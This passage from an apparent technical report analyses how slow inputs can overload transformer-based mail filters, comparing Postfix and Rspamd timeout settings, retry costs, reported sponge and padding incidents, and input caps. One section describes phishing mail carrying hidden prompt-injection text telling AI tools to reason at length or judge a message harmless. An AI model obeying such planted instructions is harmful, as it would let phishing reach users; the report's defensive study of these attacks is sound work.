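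Sullivan (2026) reported such a failure in *Potential bug, but more likely a heads up/documention and feature request*. Rspamd was trying to reach a database at the wrong address, and the connection hung instead of failing at once. Messages hit the processing limit, and Rspamd returned "no action" for them. In a test system, normal results would have taken 145 seconds.

A filter's own rule applies only if its time limit is shorter than the mail server's. Dr.Web's *Configuring Operation Using Milter Protocol*, a manual for a commercial mail scanner, therefore recommends setting Postfix's content limit higher than the scanner's processing limit.

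### When a classifier would miss these limits

One pass through a fixed-depth classifier is far too short to reach any of these limits. In the earlier example, a full window takes 44 milliseconds. At that speed, a filter that splits long messages into windows without limiting their number would need about 180 windows to exceed 8 seconds. That is 93,000 tokens, which is roughly 370 kilobytes of ordinary English text, or 93 kilobytes of text with one character per token. Exceeding 300 seconds would take about 3.5 megabytes of text with one character per token.

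Much shorter messages can also reach the time limits if they have to queue. In the earlier example with 150 messages per second, the wait grew by about a third of a second every second. If the limits include the wait for the model, messages start to exceed Rspamd's 8-second limit after less than half a minute and Postfix's 300-second limit after about 15 minutes.

The server may run out of connections long before Postfix's content limit expires. At 150 messages per second, a 10-second wait keeps 1,500 senders connected at once. A server that allows only 1,000 connections will turn some senders away or leave them waiting for a greeting. Those senders try again later, much as they would after a temporary failure, but they include some whose mail the quick early checks would have refused.

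A time limit doesn't always stop the work. SpamAssassin's timer can't interrupt a runaway regular-expression match. If a mail server stops waiting, the filter may keep working on a verdict that nobody will use.

### One late message under four settings

Postfix has four possible actions when a milter fails. Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives at 9:00 and the filter has not answered by 9:05.

Under the default setting, "tempfail", Postfix replies with a temporary failure and the supplier's server keeps the invoice. Klensin recommends waiting at least 30 minutes before retrying, so the invoice might arrive at 9:35, a delay that does little harm. If the filter is still overloaded, the supplier's server keeps trying and generally gives up only after four or five days.

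With "accept", Postfix proceeds as if the filter did not exist, so the invoice arrives at 9:05. So does any phishing message that reached the filter at the same time. The attacker's slow messages also reach inboxes, whereas a temporary failure would have kept them out for the moment.

With "reject", Postfix refuses the invoice permanently, and the supplier's server should report the failure to the supplier. The invoice arrives only if someone at the supplier sees the report and sends it again. An automated sender may never resend it. A brief overload can therefore permanently lose legitimate mail, although waiting half an hour might have been enough to deliver it.

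With "quarantine", available since Postfix 2.6, the server accepts the invoice but freezes it in a "hold" queue. The supplier's server receives a success code, so it doesn't resend the invoice, which stays in the queue until an administrator releases it. If this happens to 100 messages per second for ten minutes, the queue grows by 60,000 messages. Nobody can review that many by hand, and running them through the filter again leaves less capacity for new mail.

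| Postfix setting | Sender receives | Message | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| tempfail | Temporary failure | Stays with the sender, who tries again | Delay |
| accept | Success | Arrives unfiltered | Spam and phishing get through |
| reject | Permanent failure | Returns to the sender | Loss of legitimate mail |
| quarantine | Success | Stays frozen on the server | A growing hold queue |

### Failing open or failing closed

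Depending on which of the four settings the server uses, an attacker who slows the filter can either get unfiltered mail into inboxes, if the server fails open, or stop everyone's mail, if it fails closed.

A mail server that fails closed with a temporary failure relies on the sender to keep the message and try again, a feature of email that most online services lack. An hour's overload then normally delays mail by a few hours, and no mail is lost. Failing closed this way is the better choice when the filter is the main barrier against malware or phishing, the operator can restore service well within four days, and the filter has enough spare capacity to process the returning mail. It is a poor choice where people depend on prompt delivery, for example at a help desk that handles emergencies.

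Deferring a message also fails if the program delivering it can't try again. Getmail, for example, fetches messages from a mailbox elsewhere and feeds them to the local server. A user in the forum thread *Rspamd soft reject email with getMail (wbilger)* complained that messages Rspamd deferred in this setup "cannot be resent so are essentially lost".

Failing open makes sense when the classifier only sorts mail into the inbox and the junk folder and other checks still block dangerous attachments. A failure then means more junk in the inbox for an hour. SpamAssassin's client fails open by default, which its manual calls "safe fallback". It is safe in that no mail disappears, and it suits a filter that breaks by accident. It is less suitable if an attacker can choose when the filter fails and send a phishing message during the failure.

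Since version 3.0, Postfix has let operators set time limits and a default action separately for each milter. A virus scanner can keep the temporary failure while a transformer that only detects spam gets "accept". The Postfix documentation's example for a "non-critical" filter uses "accept" and a 10-second limit on connecting. However, an overloaded classifier may still accept connections promptly, and the sender would then wait up to 300 seconds for a verdict unless the operator also shortened the content limit.

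Postfix 3.2 and later also lets operators set milter settings by the sender's network address. When the filter is late, an operator could deliver mail from known business partners and defer mail from strangers. This avoids delaying the partners' mail, but it also delivers unfiltered mail from any partner whose server an attacker has taken over.

Another compromise is to decide with the results available at the deadline. When Rspamd's time limit expires, the 2018 code stops the checks and continues to a verdict. If the operator has turned on `soft_reject_on_timeout`, Rspamd tells the mail server to defer the message unless the results already justify rejecting it. With the setting off, Rspamd applies its usual thresholds to the incomplete score. Martinec notes that SpamAssassin has offered a similar option since version 3.3.0 and recommends it for filtering before the queue. The option stops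 lengthy rule checks at a deadline and still returns a result.

This works best if the checks that need little compute run first. A late transformer then adds nothing to the score while blocklists and simple rules still count, so the attacker has disabled only one check. But in Sullivan's case the incomplete results were not enough for Rspamd to take any action, so a partial score can amount to failing open.

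### What a retry costs

A temporary failure postpones work and may increase it. A message that times out *k* times requires *k* unsuccessful scans, plus one more if it gets through. Failing open requires only one scan, because the sender does not resend the message.

Klensin suggests two delivery attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours, for at least four or five days. Over four to five days, that is 33 to 61 attempts. If every scan of a message runs until the time limit expires without finishing, scanning that message takes a total of 4 to 8 minutes with an 8-second limit and 3 to 5 hours with a 300-second limit.

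An attacker can leave the resending to an ordinary mail provider, whose server queues the message and follows the retry schedule. One submission can therefore cause dozens of scans. Filters that accept unlimited windows or contain a faulty regular expression are exposed to this. A fixed-depth classifier with a single window isn't, because no message is slow enough by itself to trigger retries.

If an overloaded queue causes the timeouts, a retry will probably succeed once the load falls, but retries can also prolong the overload. If a share *p* of all attempts time out at random, a message needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, which is two if half of them time out and ten if 90% do. These retries add more work if the filter keeps a message in its queue after the mail server stops waiting, because it will then scan the message for no purpose. A filter that drops the message at that point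 may not have started work on it.

Deferred mail can also cause a second overload. Suppose the filter in the earlier example fails for ten minutes while 135 short, legitimate messages arrive per second. The server defers 81,000 of them. If every sender waits 30 minutes, the deferred messages return over a ten-minute period alongside new mail, and the filter receives 270 messages per second when it can classify only 200. If the senders spread their attempts evenly over an hour, the load rises only to about 158 per second, which the filter can handle. The sending servers control the timing, so the receiving operator can only keep capacity in reserve or limit connections.

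The sender learns little from the reply about when to try again. Rspamd uses the same "soft reject" action for timeouts, rate limits and greylisting, so Sullivan asked for a separate timeout action. Greylisting defers mail from unfamiliar senders because much spam software never retries. An attacker's software can ignore the retry advice and resend immediately.

### Filtering after acceptance

If the filter runs after the server has accepted the message, the sender doesn't have to wait for it, so a slow filter doesn't cause senders to hang up and later send duplicates. The backlog builds up on the receiving server's disk instead, and the operator can decide which messages to process first and how often to retry them. The supplier in the example would receive a success code at 9:00 even if the invoice didn't reach its recipient until the afternoon.

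Accepting the message also makes the server responsible for it. Under Klensin's standard, the server must not lose accepted mail because of "a predictable resource shortage", which arguably includes a filter too small for its load. The server can no longer refuse the message during the connection, and a failure notice about spam would usually go to a forged address. Klensin advises against sending notices about hostile mail unless they are likely to be useful. The server may drop a message silently only with very high confidence that it is fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. A missing verdict can't provide that confidence, so the server's remaining choices are to wait, deliver the message unfiltered or quarantine it.

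An operator can easily choose the wrong option for SpamAssassin's client. The `-x` option turns off the safe fallback, so an error produces an exit code and the mail server can keep the message for another attempt. But the server may treat one of these codes, "service unavailable", as permanent and return the message to its sender. The `-X` option changes that code to a temporary failure. When the client is set only to check whether a message is spam, an exit code of 0 means either "not spam" or "processing failed", so a script that looks only at the code will treat unscanned mail as clean.

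LevelBlue says its mail filter MailMarshal searches message text without a time limit by default. The company recommends considering a limit only if evaluations often take more than 30 seconds. If a message exceeds the limit, MailMarshal stops evaluating it and moves it to a dead-letter area, which has much the same effect as a quarantine.

### Messages too large to scan

A sender can sometimes avoid the filter without slowing it. By default, SpamAssassin's client doesn't submit messages above 500 kilobytes and returns them unprocessed with an exit code of 0. There is a separate exit code for messages that are too big, but according to the manual the client never uses it. Turning off the safe fallback therefore doesn't change how the client handles these messages, and a system that defers mail when the scanner is down may still deliver every large message unscanned.

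SpamAssassin's size limit prevents large messages from tying up the scanner, but it also lets a spammer bypass the scanner by attaching a big picture. This is much easier than overloading the filter and works with a single message. Legitimate mail also exceeds the limit. Meyerhans (2025), in *spamc.README.Debian*, a note for Debian users, says modern email is likely to do so "fairly regularly" and suggests a higher limit on machines with enough processing power and memory. The client allows a limit of up to 256 megabytes. Rspamd's default maximum is 50 megabytes, a hundred times SpamAssassin's.

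In SpamAssassin's *Bug 7019*, developers discussed varying the size limit with the load, so that fewer large messages would be scanned during traffic peaks. A contributor praised the idea because it would reduce spam detection only when absolutely necessary. It would help with ordinary peaks, but an attacker could create a peak to lower the limit and then send a message just above it.

The size of a whole message is a poor guide to how much computation a transformer needs to classify it if the transformer reads only the first 512 tokens. A two-line message with a large photograph takes almost no work once the parser has separated the text from the attachment, while 93 kilobytes of hostile text can take 8 seconds if the filter reads all of it.

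### Defaults and real configurations

Documentation doesn't show how many operators use a given setting, and even defaults are hard to establish. Stakhov's 2018 change added `soft_reject_on_timeout` to Rspamd, off by default. In *problem with rspam* (natan, 2025), an operator running version 3.11.0 listed a configuration with the setting on and the same explanatory comments as the original file, so the developers may have since changed the default. A year later, Sullivan's system had it off. The official list of Rspamd options doesn't give a default.

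Operators also change settings when something goes wrong. A user named natan asked for help because Rspamd was deferring mail, and one message in the log had reached the time limit at 8,001.5 milliseconds. In *problem with rspam*, Haywood (2025) suggested turning the deferral off or allowing more time, and finding out what was timing out and why. Turning deferral off ends the complaints about late mail, but the filter then stops deferring messages it hasn't finished checking.

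Packaged products add their own settings. Danami's *Milter Settings* describes a product that starts the Amavis milter with an option to let messages pass unchecked if Amavis fails. An operator who installs it may get a filter that fails open without having chosen that.

Operators can reliably find out what a particular system does by delaying its filter on purpose. Ivanov, a developer of the Proxmox mail gateway, tested a change to its Postfix settings by adding a 200-second pause before the virus scan. An operator can put a similar pause before the classifier, send a test message and see whether it arrives, comes back or waits in a queue.

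## Reports from deployed systems

The best-known sponge attack on a commercial service used 50-character inputs to make Microsoft's Azure translator up to 6,000 times slower. That result depends on features of translation that a mail classifier lacks. In mail systems, the recorded slowdowns come from faults in the code that parses messages. Phishing senders pad messages with text intended for the filter, but the companies that report this don't give scanning times.

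### Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues used Azure's translation service as ordinary paying customers and knew nothing about the model behind it. They ran the genetic search described earlier with 500 strings and 50 rounds, ranking the strings by how long Azure took to respond. Four consecutive runs account for about half of their roughly 200,000 queries. Azure took about 1 millisecond on average to respond to ordinary text, and its slowest response during the attack took 6 seconds.

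All four runs found slow strings. The researchers repeated the search partly to check that Azure was not throttling their account. The replies are better evidence against throttling, because some were thousands of characters long and would have taken a while to produce even without it.

The factor of 6,000 compares Azure's slowest translation with its average of 1 millisecond, which is remarkably low. On the researchers' own graphics card, four translation models took 0.09 to 0.31 seconds to translate ordinary text of 15 characters, or 90 to 310 times as long as Azure. The times for hostile text were much closer, with two of the four models taking about 7.2 seconds and Azure taking 6. If Azure had needed 0.3 seconds for an ordinary sentence, the same attack would have produced a factor of 20.

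Caching may explain the low baseline. The response times rose and fell during each search, which had not happened on the researchers' own hardware. They suspected that Azure stored its answers and returned them almost at once for repeated strings. If Azure had also stored translations of the ordinary sentences, the 1 millisecond would be the time for a lookup rather than a translation. The researchers had no information about Azure's caching, so this remains a guess.

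A classifier would not slow down this much, because most of the 6 seconds was spent writing the long replies. Fifty characters of ordinary letters and punctuation make at most about 50 tokens, fewer than in the short reply that took 5 milliseconds in the earlier example. A message would need at least 70 kilobytes of text to occupy that filter for 6 seconds, and the filter would have to process all of it in windows.

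The experiment also measured only the delay to the researchers' own requests, not whether other customers had to wait. To limit the effect on the service, they sent one string at a time, worked at night and used 50 characters, although Azure accepted 10,000. The experiment shows that an outsider can find slow inputs for a deployed model by timing its replies. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and worked with the company to add sponge examples to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

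### Faults in SpamAssassin's parsing

Real messages have made SpamAssassin's scans time out with no neural network involved. In versions before 3.4.2, the cause was HTML with certain unclosed tags. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2017-15705.

SpamAssassin uses a separate library to parse HTML. The library reports when a tag opens, what text follows and when the tag closes. For certain tags, it reported a close immediately after the open, even though the message contained no closing tag. SpamAssassin therefore never received the report of text in between that it needed to handle these tags normally, and some messages took far longer to scan than expected.

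According to NVD, such messages had appeared in real mail, but the developers did not believe that anyone had sent them to disrupt a service. The senders may have used software that writes bad HTML. The developers were worried that someone would start to exploit the flaw deliberately. Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat issued advisories.

A fault like this can take up far more time than a transformer does. SpamAssassin's client waits up to 600 seconds for a result. A message that kept the scanner busy for that long would use as much scanner time as 13,600 full windows in the earlier example. By default, the client would then return the message unscanned, so a sender could use one message to both delay other people's mail and avoid the filter.

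SpamAssassin's developers fixed another such flaw in December 2019. In versions before 3.4.3, a sender could craft a message that used excessive resources, according to GCVE's *CVE-2019-12420* (2019), a copy of the public vulnerability record. The developers said they would not publish the details. This makes the flaw harder to exploit on servers that still run an old version, but operators also can't easily tell whether it caused a slow scan in the past.

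The record rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, because an attacker can exploit it over the network without an account or any action by the recipient. An older scoring system gives it 5.0, mainly because it counts the loss of availability as partial. Neither score reflects a measured delay. The record also includes a statistical forecast from November 2026, which gives about a 7% chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. Operators can remove both flaws by upgrading SpamAssassin.

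### Slow text preparation in a model library

Transformer filters have their own code for preparing text. Many developers run BERT and similar models with Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face with tokenisers and other text-processing functions for hundreds of models. Recent advisories describe three places where the library used inefficient regular expressions.

One flaw was in the tokeniser for Marian, a family of translation models. In version 4.52.4, crafted text could keep the processor busy while the tokeniser looked for a language code to remove, according to *CVE-2025-6638* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. *PYSEC-2026-1988* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a similar flaw in a function that normalises numbers in English text. Version 4.53.0 fixed both.

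The fault in the code for Nougat, a model that turns images of documents into text, was potentially worse. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1982* (2026) reports that processing time could grow exponentially with crafted input, as in the earlier example of a run of the letter "a". The faulty function is in the tokeniser's file, but it cleans up the model's output, so a slow step can also come after the model has run.

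BERT uses none of these functions, so a filter that loads the library only to run a BERT-style classifier never calls them, even if its version of the library is vulnerable. The filter would be exposed if it used a Marian model to translate foreign-language mail before classifying it. A security scanner that only checks version numbers would flag the filter in either case.

The published severity scores and dates are poor guides to the risk. INCIBE rates the Marian flaw 7.5, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1981* (2026) rates it 5.3. The scoring formula produces this gap when one assessor rates the loss of availability as high and the other rates it as low. OSV published all three entries in July 2026, although one flaw has an identifier from 2024 and the other two have identifiers from 2025. Counting advisories by publication date would therefore wrongly suggest a burst of new tokeniser flaws.

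Still, a similar mistake could occur in any code that cleans up mail before classification. BERT's 512-token window would not limit the resulting delay, because the filter can count tokens only after the tokeniser has processed the text. An operator who times only the model will miss this delay, so the parser, the tokeniser and the model each need their own timer.

### Hidden text in phishing mail

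Phishing senders already make filters process much more text than the recipient sees. In a technique called text salting, they add harmless text and hide it, for instance by setting the font size to zero. The harmless words dilute the suspicious ones.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million messages with hidden text between April and mid-July in one type of campaign, which offered rewards and gift cards from retailers. The hidden text included random stories and project notes. Generative AI lets the senders write a different story for every message. In Barracuda's example, a 20-word link sits inside a 400-word invisible story. The company says the aim is to get the messages misclassified, and it gives no scanning times.

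A 400-word story fills or nearly fills BERT's window. If adding one raised the time to classify a message from 5 milliseconds to 44, a million such messages would add about 11 hours of work for one machine. That work would be spread over roughly three months and all of Barracuda's customers, so any one customer would hardly notice it.

A larger wave came in February 2026. Microsoft (2026) was searching email for hidden instructions to AI tools, written in Unicode characters that mail programs do not display. Instead, it found finance-themed phishing that used the same characters to get past filters. Matching messages rose about a hundredfold on 9 February, from a few thousand a day, and peaked at more than 2.3 million on 11 February.

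Even if every one of those messages had filled a BERT window, one machine could have processed them in about 28 hours, so two machines could have handled the day's total for all the customers Microsoft was monitoring. The same volume could overload one small filter if a sender aimed it there. The peak comes to about 27 messages per second. The filter in the earlier example, already handling 100 short messages per second, could easily take 27 more short ones, but 27 full windows would bring its load to 1.7 seconds of work every second, and its queue would grow.

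The invisible characters may not fill the window, because the number of tokens they produce depends on the tokeniser. The original BERT code deletes them before it splits the text into tokens. A tokeniser that represents unfamiliar characters as bytes can produce four tokens for each one.

Some padding makes more work for the parser than for the model. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes messages with large numbers of useless HTML tags and with comments scattered through their attachments. A filter that strips markup has to process all of this, but the model then sees little or none of it. Cisco Talos calls the effect of salting on mail defences "underexplored". Its own examples concern wrong answers. In one, a small language model misjudged the intent of a phishing message after the researchers added a little hidden text.

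Cisco Talos recommends removing hidden text before the message reaches the detection engines. This would save computation as well as protect accuracy, although the filter must first work out which text is hidden. Hidden text doesn't prove bad intent, because many legitimate newsletters carry one layout for phones and another for computers, and the mail program hides whichever it doesn't need.

In 2026, Sublime Security found a whole romance novel hidden in a phishing message, in type too small for a person to read. The senders apparently hoped that the novel would make the message look harmless. "We did not see it work," the company's Luke Wescott told IT Brew. A novel of 70,000 words takes up about 400 kilobytes. At 44 milliseconds per window, a filter with no limit on the number of windows would need between 8 and 9 seconds to process it, just over Rspamd's default time limit.

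### Padding to exceed a time limit

At least one security company, KnowBe4, thinks that some senders also want to make the scan take too long. In *Creating Noise*, Dyer (2026), who works for the company, examined 40 phishing messages in which a long stretch of blank lines separated the lure from harmless text below it. Only eight had fewer than 100 line breaks, and the average was 157. According to Dyer, senders add the extra text because it may outweigh the suspicious content and may delay the scan, and some security tools release a message if scanning takes too long.

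That behaviour is plausible, since SpamAssassin's client and one Postfix setting do the same. But Dyer names no tool that released these messages and gives no scanning times. All 40 came from messages that KnowBe4's own product had identified, so the sample can't show how often the technique succeeds.

The blank lines are unlikely to slow a BERT-style classifier, because BERT's tokeniser discards white space. They mainly stop the recipient from scrolling down to the harmless text, which does add tokens. On average, 63% of that text imitated bulk mail from real companies, 31% was a legitimate email thread and 6% was random text. SC Media's *Phishing emails target AI defenses with unique obfuscation* reports these figures as shares of the messages, but 6% of the 40 messages would be 2.4, so the figures more probably describe the average mixture within a message.

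The added links could matter more to some filters. Messages with links had an average of 1.87 malicious ones and 4.68 legitimate ones, so the padding multiplied the number of links by 3.5. A filter that looks up every link, or runs a model on each, would do 3.5 times as much of that work. The extra computation would come from repeating the work for each item in the text, as with the pronoun task in the laboratory tests.

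The closest case to a sponge attack on a mail filter is an attachment that Kopriva (2026) analysed for the SANS Internet Storm Center in *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment*. The attachment was a fake SharePoint page of 2,589 kilobytes, far larger than usual. The sender had encoded each character as six characters. Decoding reduced the file to 431 kilobytes, and only the first 11 kilobytes were the working page. The rest was an HTML comment that repeated one letter hundreds of thousands of times.

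Kopriva considers two explanations for the padding that involve AI. It might dilute the malicious part until a classifier no longer flags the page, or exceed a scanner's time or data budget, so that the scanner stops early or skips the file. Kopriva finds the second explanation more likely. The padding comes after the malicious code, where it hides nothing, and a single repeated letter uses up a budget as well as carefully written text would. Kopriva stresses that this is "only an informed speculation". The idea that slow scans lead to release comes from Dyer's article, so the two reports do not confirm each other.

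An older explanation is that the sender wanted to exceed a limit on file size. Kopriva doubts this because current products usually accept attachments of tens of megabytes. However, SpamAssassin's client skips any message over 500 kilobytes by default, and this attachment was five times that size. A sender who didn't know which filter each recipient used could have had such limits in mind, although the filter that received this message caught it.

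The same attachment could cost a transformer filter almost nothing or a great deal, depending on what happens before the model:

| What the filter does with the attachment | Approximate tokens | Time at 44 ms per window |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decodes it and removes comments | under 3,000 | under 0.3 s |
| Reads the encoded file, first window only | 512 | 0.04 s |
| Reads the whole encoded file in windows | 650,000 | 56 s |

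These estimates assume four characters per token, which is probably too high for the encoded file. If the filter decoded the attachment but kept the comment, the repeated letter would still add very little to the original BERT's input, because BERT's code replaces any unbroken run of more than 200 letters with a single placeholder token. Only a filter that gave the model the raw file, with no limit on the number of windows, would exceed Rspamd's 8-second limit, and it would still finish well within Postfix's 300-second limit.

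### A message that asked AI tools to think longer

In August 2025, a phishing message aimed at Gmail users contained text that seemed to ask directly for extra computation. The visible part warned that a password was about to expire. A plain-text section, which most mail programs hide when there is an HTML version, told AI systems to reason in many layers and consider at least ten perspectives.

OffSeq's *New Gmail Phishing Scam Uses AI-Style Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* traces the report to a 24 August post on the blog Malware Analysis, Phishing, and Email Scams. The analyst who wrote it, Anurag, thought the wording strongly suggested an attempt to manipulate AI tools but was not certain. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, quotes Anurag as saying it "could also be obfuscation noise or even a false flag".

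Nobody showed that the text caused any delay. Apostol and Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* both describe delays only as a possibility, and neither gives a response time. The message did reach an inbox, but Cyber Security News attributes this to its delivery through SendGrid, a legitimate bulk-mail service, and to its passing two of the three usual sender checks.

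Both articles also describe the likely target as the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious messages. These tools often work on mail that has already arrived, so slowing them would delay warnings but not mail delivery.

A BERT-style classifier can't follow an instruction to think longer, so such an instruction takes no more compute to process than other text with the same number of tokens. A filter built on a reasoning model might comply, but the large overheads measured for such models came mostly from puzzles and decoy problems that researchers had designed and tested. A plain request for more thought may have much less effect.

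The request was also unusual for a phishing sender. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that nearly all the hidden instructions Sublime Security finds in real mail try to make an AI tool judge the message harmless. A wrong verdict helps a phishing sender directly, but a delay helps only if the system then delivers the message unchecked.

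### Why an attack could go unreported

None of these reports documents a sponge attack on a transformer mail filter. Kopriva's attachment comes closest, but the sender's motive is a guess and the scanning time is unknown. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because security companies mostly look for suspicious content. Microsoft found its wave with a signature for invisible characters, and Barracuda counted messages by their hidden text. Neither method would detect a message that was only slow to process.

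A successful attack could also be mistaken for another problem. If the filter fails open, the phishing message arrives in the inbox, and an investigator may conclude that the model misclassified it when the model never finished. If the filter fails closed, the operator sees deferred mail and a busy processor, which a surge in newsletters could also cause. To distinguish an attack from these other causes, an operator needs to log each message's size, token count and number of windows, the time each stage took, and whether the verdict came from a completed scan or an expired limit.

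## Limits on input length

A length cap works even if the operator never finds out whether a slow message was an attack. It applies the same limit to every message without judging whether the text is hostile, so it cannot misclassify an attack. A detector has to make that judgement, and attackers can rewrite their text until it passes. Gu and colleagues report that the puzzles from *ReasoningBomb* got past three detectors between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time. A cap also affects legitimate messages that exceed it, such as newsletters and long threads. How many it affects depends on where the operator sets the limit, not on the attacker's effort.

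### Where to put the cap

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it. One of their examples is an image model that draws many boxes around possible objects, then compares them to remove duplicates. Under attack, the model returned 152 to 300 boxes. Lowering the maximum from 300 to 10 reduced this to 6 to 8, but the software applied the limit after comparing the boxes. The cap therefore reduced the work for later stages but not the number of comparisons.

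Truncating to 512 tokens limits the model's work but not the tokeniser's when the tokeniser processes the whole text first. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a classifier based on ModernBERT that reads up to 512 tokens in one pass. Laya's software turns the whole text into tokens and then keeps the first ones that fit. If a filter that works this way accepted 50 megabytes of text and its tokeniser processed 10 megabytes per second, tokenising would take 5 seconds, over a hundred times as long as the 44 milliseconds for a full window in the earlier example.

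Caps can lose their benefit if one stage is left uncapped. TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects through a video, limits the number of objects entering each matching stage. In one tracker, these caps cut the tracking time under attack from 140 milliseconds to 13. In another, tracking took 10.94 seconds under attack, of which 10.85 were spent on a step that ran before the capped stages.

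A mail filter therefore needs a cap before each expensive stage:

| Limit on | Comes before | Prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the whole message | Decoding | Very large messages |
| Bytes in each HTML part | HTML parsing | Long markup and comments |
| Bytes of extracted text | Tokenising | Long text that truncation would discard anyway |
| Tokens | The model | Long passes |
| Windows or links | Repeated passes | Many passes for one message |

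The first limit has to be high because legitimate messages carry photographs and documents, but the limits on text can be much lower. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 7475*, a contributor suggested skipping only the large attachments in a large message and scanning the rest, since the headers alone can reveal spam. SpamAssassin 3.4.3 added a separate limit, `body_part_scan_size`.

Rspamd's *[Feature] Add html parsing limit* added a maximum length for HTML. In that version, an operator who set the new limit would have changed the maximum word length instead, because the setting pointed to the wrong variable. Sending an oversized test message would reveal such a mistake.

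Rspamd also processes at most 10,240 links and 1,024 recipients per message. These limits may suit quick lookups, but a filter that ran a 5-millisecond model on every link would take about 51 seconds to process 10,240 links. An operator who adds a model to an existing filter has to check the old limits against the model's running time.

### Bytes, characters and tokens

A cap of 10,000 characters allows about 2,500 tokens of ordinary English, at four characters per token. *AdaPhish* (2025), which describes a phishing detector, uses an estimate of 0.2815 tokens per character, which gives 2,815 tokens for the same cap. Hostile text with one character per token would reach 10,000 tokens.

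A filter that splits text into 512-token windows can fit 510 tokens of text in each, because BERT adds two of its own. The ordinary message needs five windows, which take about 0.2 seconds, and the hostile one needs 20, which take about 0.9 seconds. An encoder with BERT-base's width, full attention and a window long enough for either message would need about eight times as much computation for the hostile message as for the ordinary one, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows faster than the length of the message.

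A cap of 10,000 characters can allow up to 40,000 tokens, because a rare symbol can take up to four tokens. A cap in bytes is safer, because each token normally uses up at least one byte, which limits 10,000 bytes to 10,000 tokens. The exception is a tokeniser that first expands some characters into several, as some do with ligatures.

A token cap limits a fixed-depth model's computation directly, whatever words the sender chooses. A byte cap only has to protect the tokeniser, so it can be set high enough that ordinary mail would reach the token cap first.

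### Handling the rest of a long message

The simplest way to limit input length is to keep the beginning of a text and drop the rest. On ordinary text, this often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024), using the first 70 tokens instead of the full text lowered accuracy from 92.35% to 91.93% and F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.786 to 0.778. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) trained Longformer, an encoder that accepts long inputs, to label texts by policy topic. Cutting the texts at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens made no significant difference.

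Other texts have more useful information at the end. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) got its best results on two collections, one of them film reviews, by keeping the first 128 tokens and the last 382. *DeepLearningBrasil@LT-EDI-2023* (2023) looked for signs of depression in social media posts and tried five ways of splitting the kept tokens between the beginning and the end, with scores ranging only from 0.606 to 0.618.

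For scam conversations by text message, *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) found that keeping the last 512 tokens worked better than keeping the first 512, because the final turns show how the conversation ended. Keeping the last 512 gave 69.8% accuracy. Longformer, which processed every conversation in full, had the same accuracy, although the paper describes Longformer as substantially better.

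These results show the errors truncation causes when nobody has arranged the text to exploit it. They are a reasonable guide to errors on legitimate mail, but not on phishing.

Splitting the text into windows avoids truncation, but the filter has to limit the number of windows and combine their results. If it flags a message whenever any window looks like spam, long legitimate messages are more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per window and independent errors, a five-window message has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and a 20-window message has a 9.5% chance. If the filter averages the results instead, a sender can offset a suspicious window by adding harmless ones.

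A boundary can also split the suspicious passage between two windows. A similar problem arose with regular expressions in Apache SpamAssassin, where *Bug 5717* proposed cutting text into blocks of 1,024 characters so that no single search could run for too long. A pattern that spanned two blocks would then fail to match. Overlapping windows solve the problem for a transformer but need more passes.

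Khan and T compared several of these methods. They built documents of 1,000 or 1,800 tokens, each with a short passage that determined the answer to a multiple-choice question, and tested the passage in seven positions. The table gives the accuracy for Laya as released and for a version trained further on short texts.

| Method | Released version | Further training | Passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
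| Beginning only | 28% | 33% | 1 |
| End only | 32% | 33% | 1 |
| Half from each end | 34% | 39% | 1 |
| Sentences that share words with the question | 32% | 41% | 1 |
| Overlapping windows | 40% | 46% | 6 or 11 |
| Whole text in a 2,048-token window | 33% | 39% | 1 longer pass |

All the scores are poor. In the study's main test, guessing would have been right 27% of the time, and always choosing the most common label would have been right 35.6% of the time. Truncation explains only part of this, because even the 2,048-token window, which held the whole document, did not help much. The released version answered 79% of questions correctly when it read the passage alone, but only 52% after the researchers added 800 tokens of office notices. Khan and T think that overlapping windows did best because each contained less distracting text. These windows needed 11 passes to cover the 1,800-token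 documents, compared with six for windows of the same size without overlap.

Training on long documents helped far more than any of these methods. With a 2,048-token window, a third version trained this way scored 70.5% across all positions in 1,800-token documents, compared with 39.8% for the version with extra training on short texts. Operators who raise a cap should therefore also train the classifier on long mail.

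A filter can also shorten a message by selecting sentences or summarising. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) kept the first 512 tokens of a document and added up to 512 tokens of sentences from the rest, chosen either at random or with TextRank, a program that ranks sentences by importance. In the 2024 comparison of shortening methods, summaries made of selected sentences did better than most kinds of truncation, but not better than keeping the beginning. A summariser has to process the whole text first, so it needs its own cap. It may also drop a 20-word lure from a 400-word story, because the lure isn't typical of the text.

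Refusing long messages takes the least computation and leaves the sender no unread portion to exploit, but it blocks legitimate mail. Some mail software instead delivers oversized messages unscanned. Truncation is a compromise. According to release notes quoted in Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 4469*, Amavis began in 2009 to pass a truncated copy of each large message to its spam scanners. A DKIM signature lets the receiving server check that nobody has altered the message. Truncation can invalidate the signature, so the filter should check it on the full message.

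### Pushing the lure out of view

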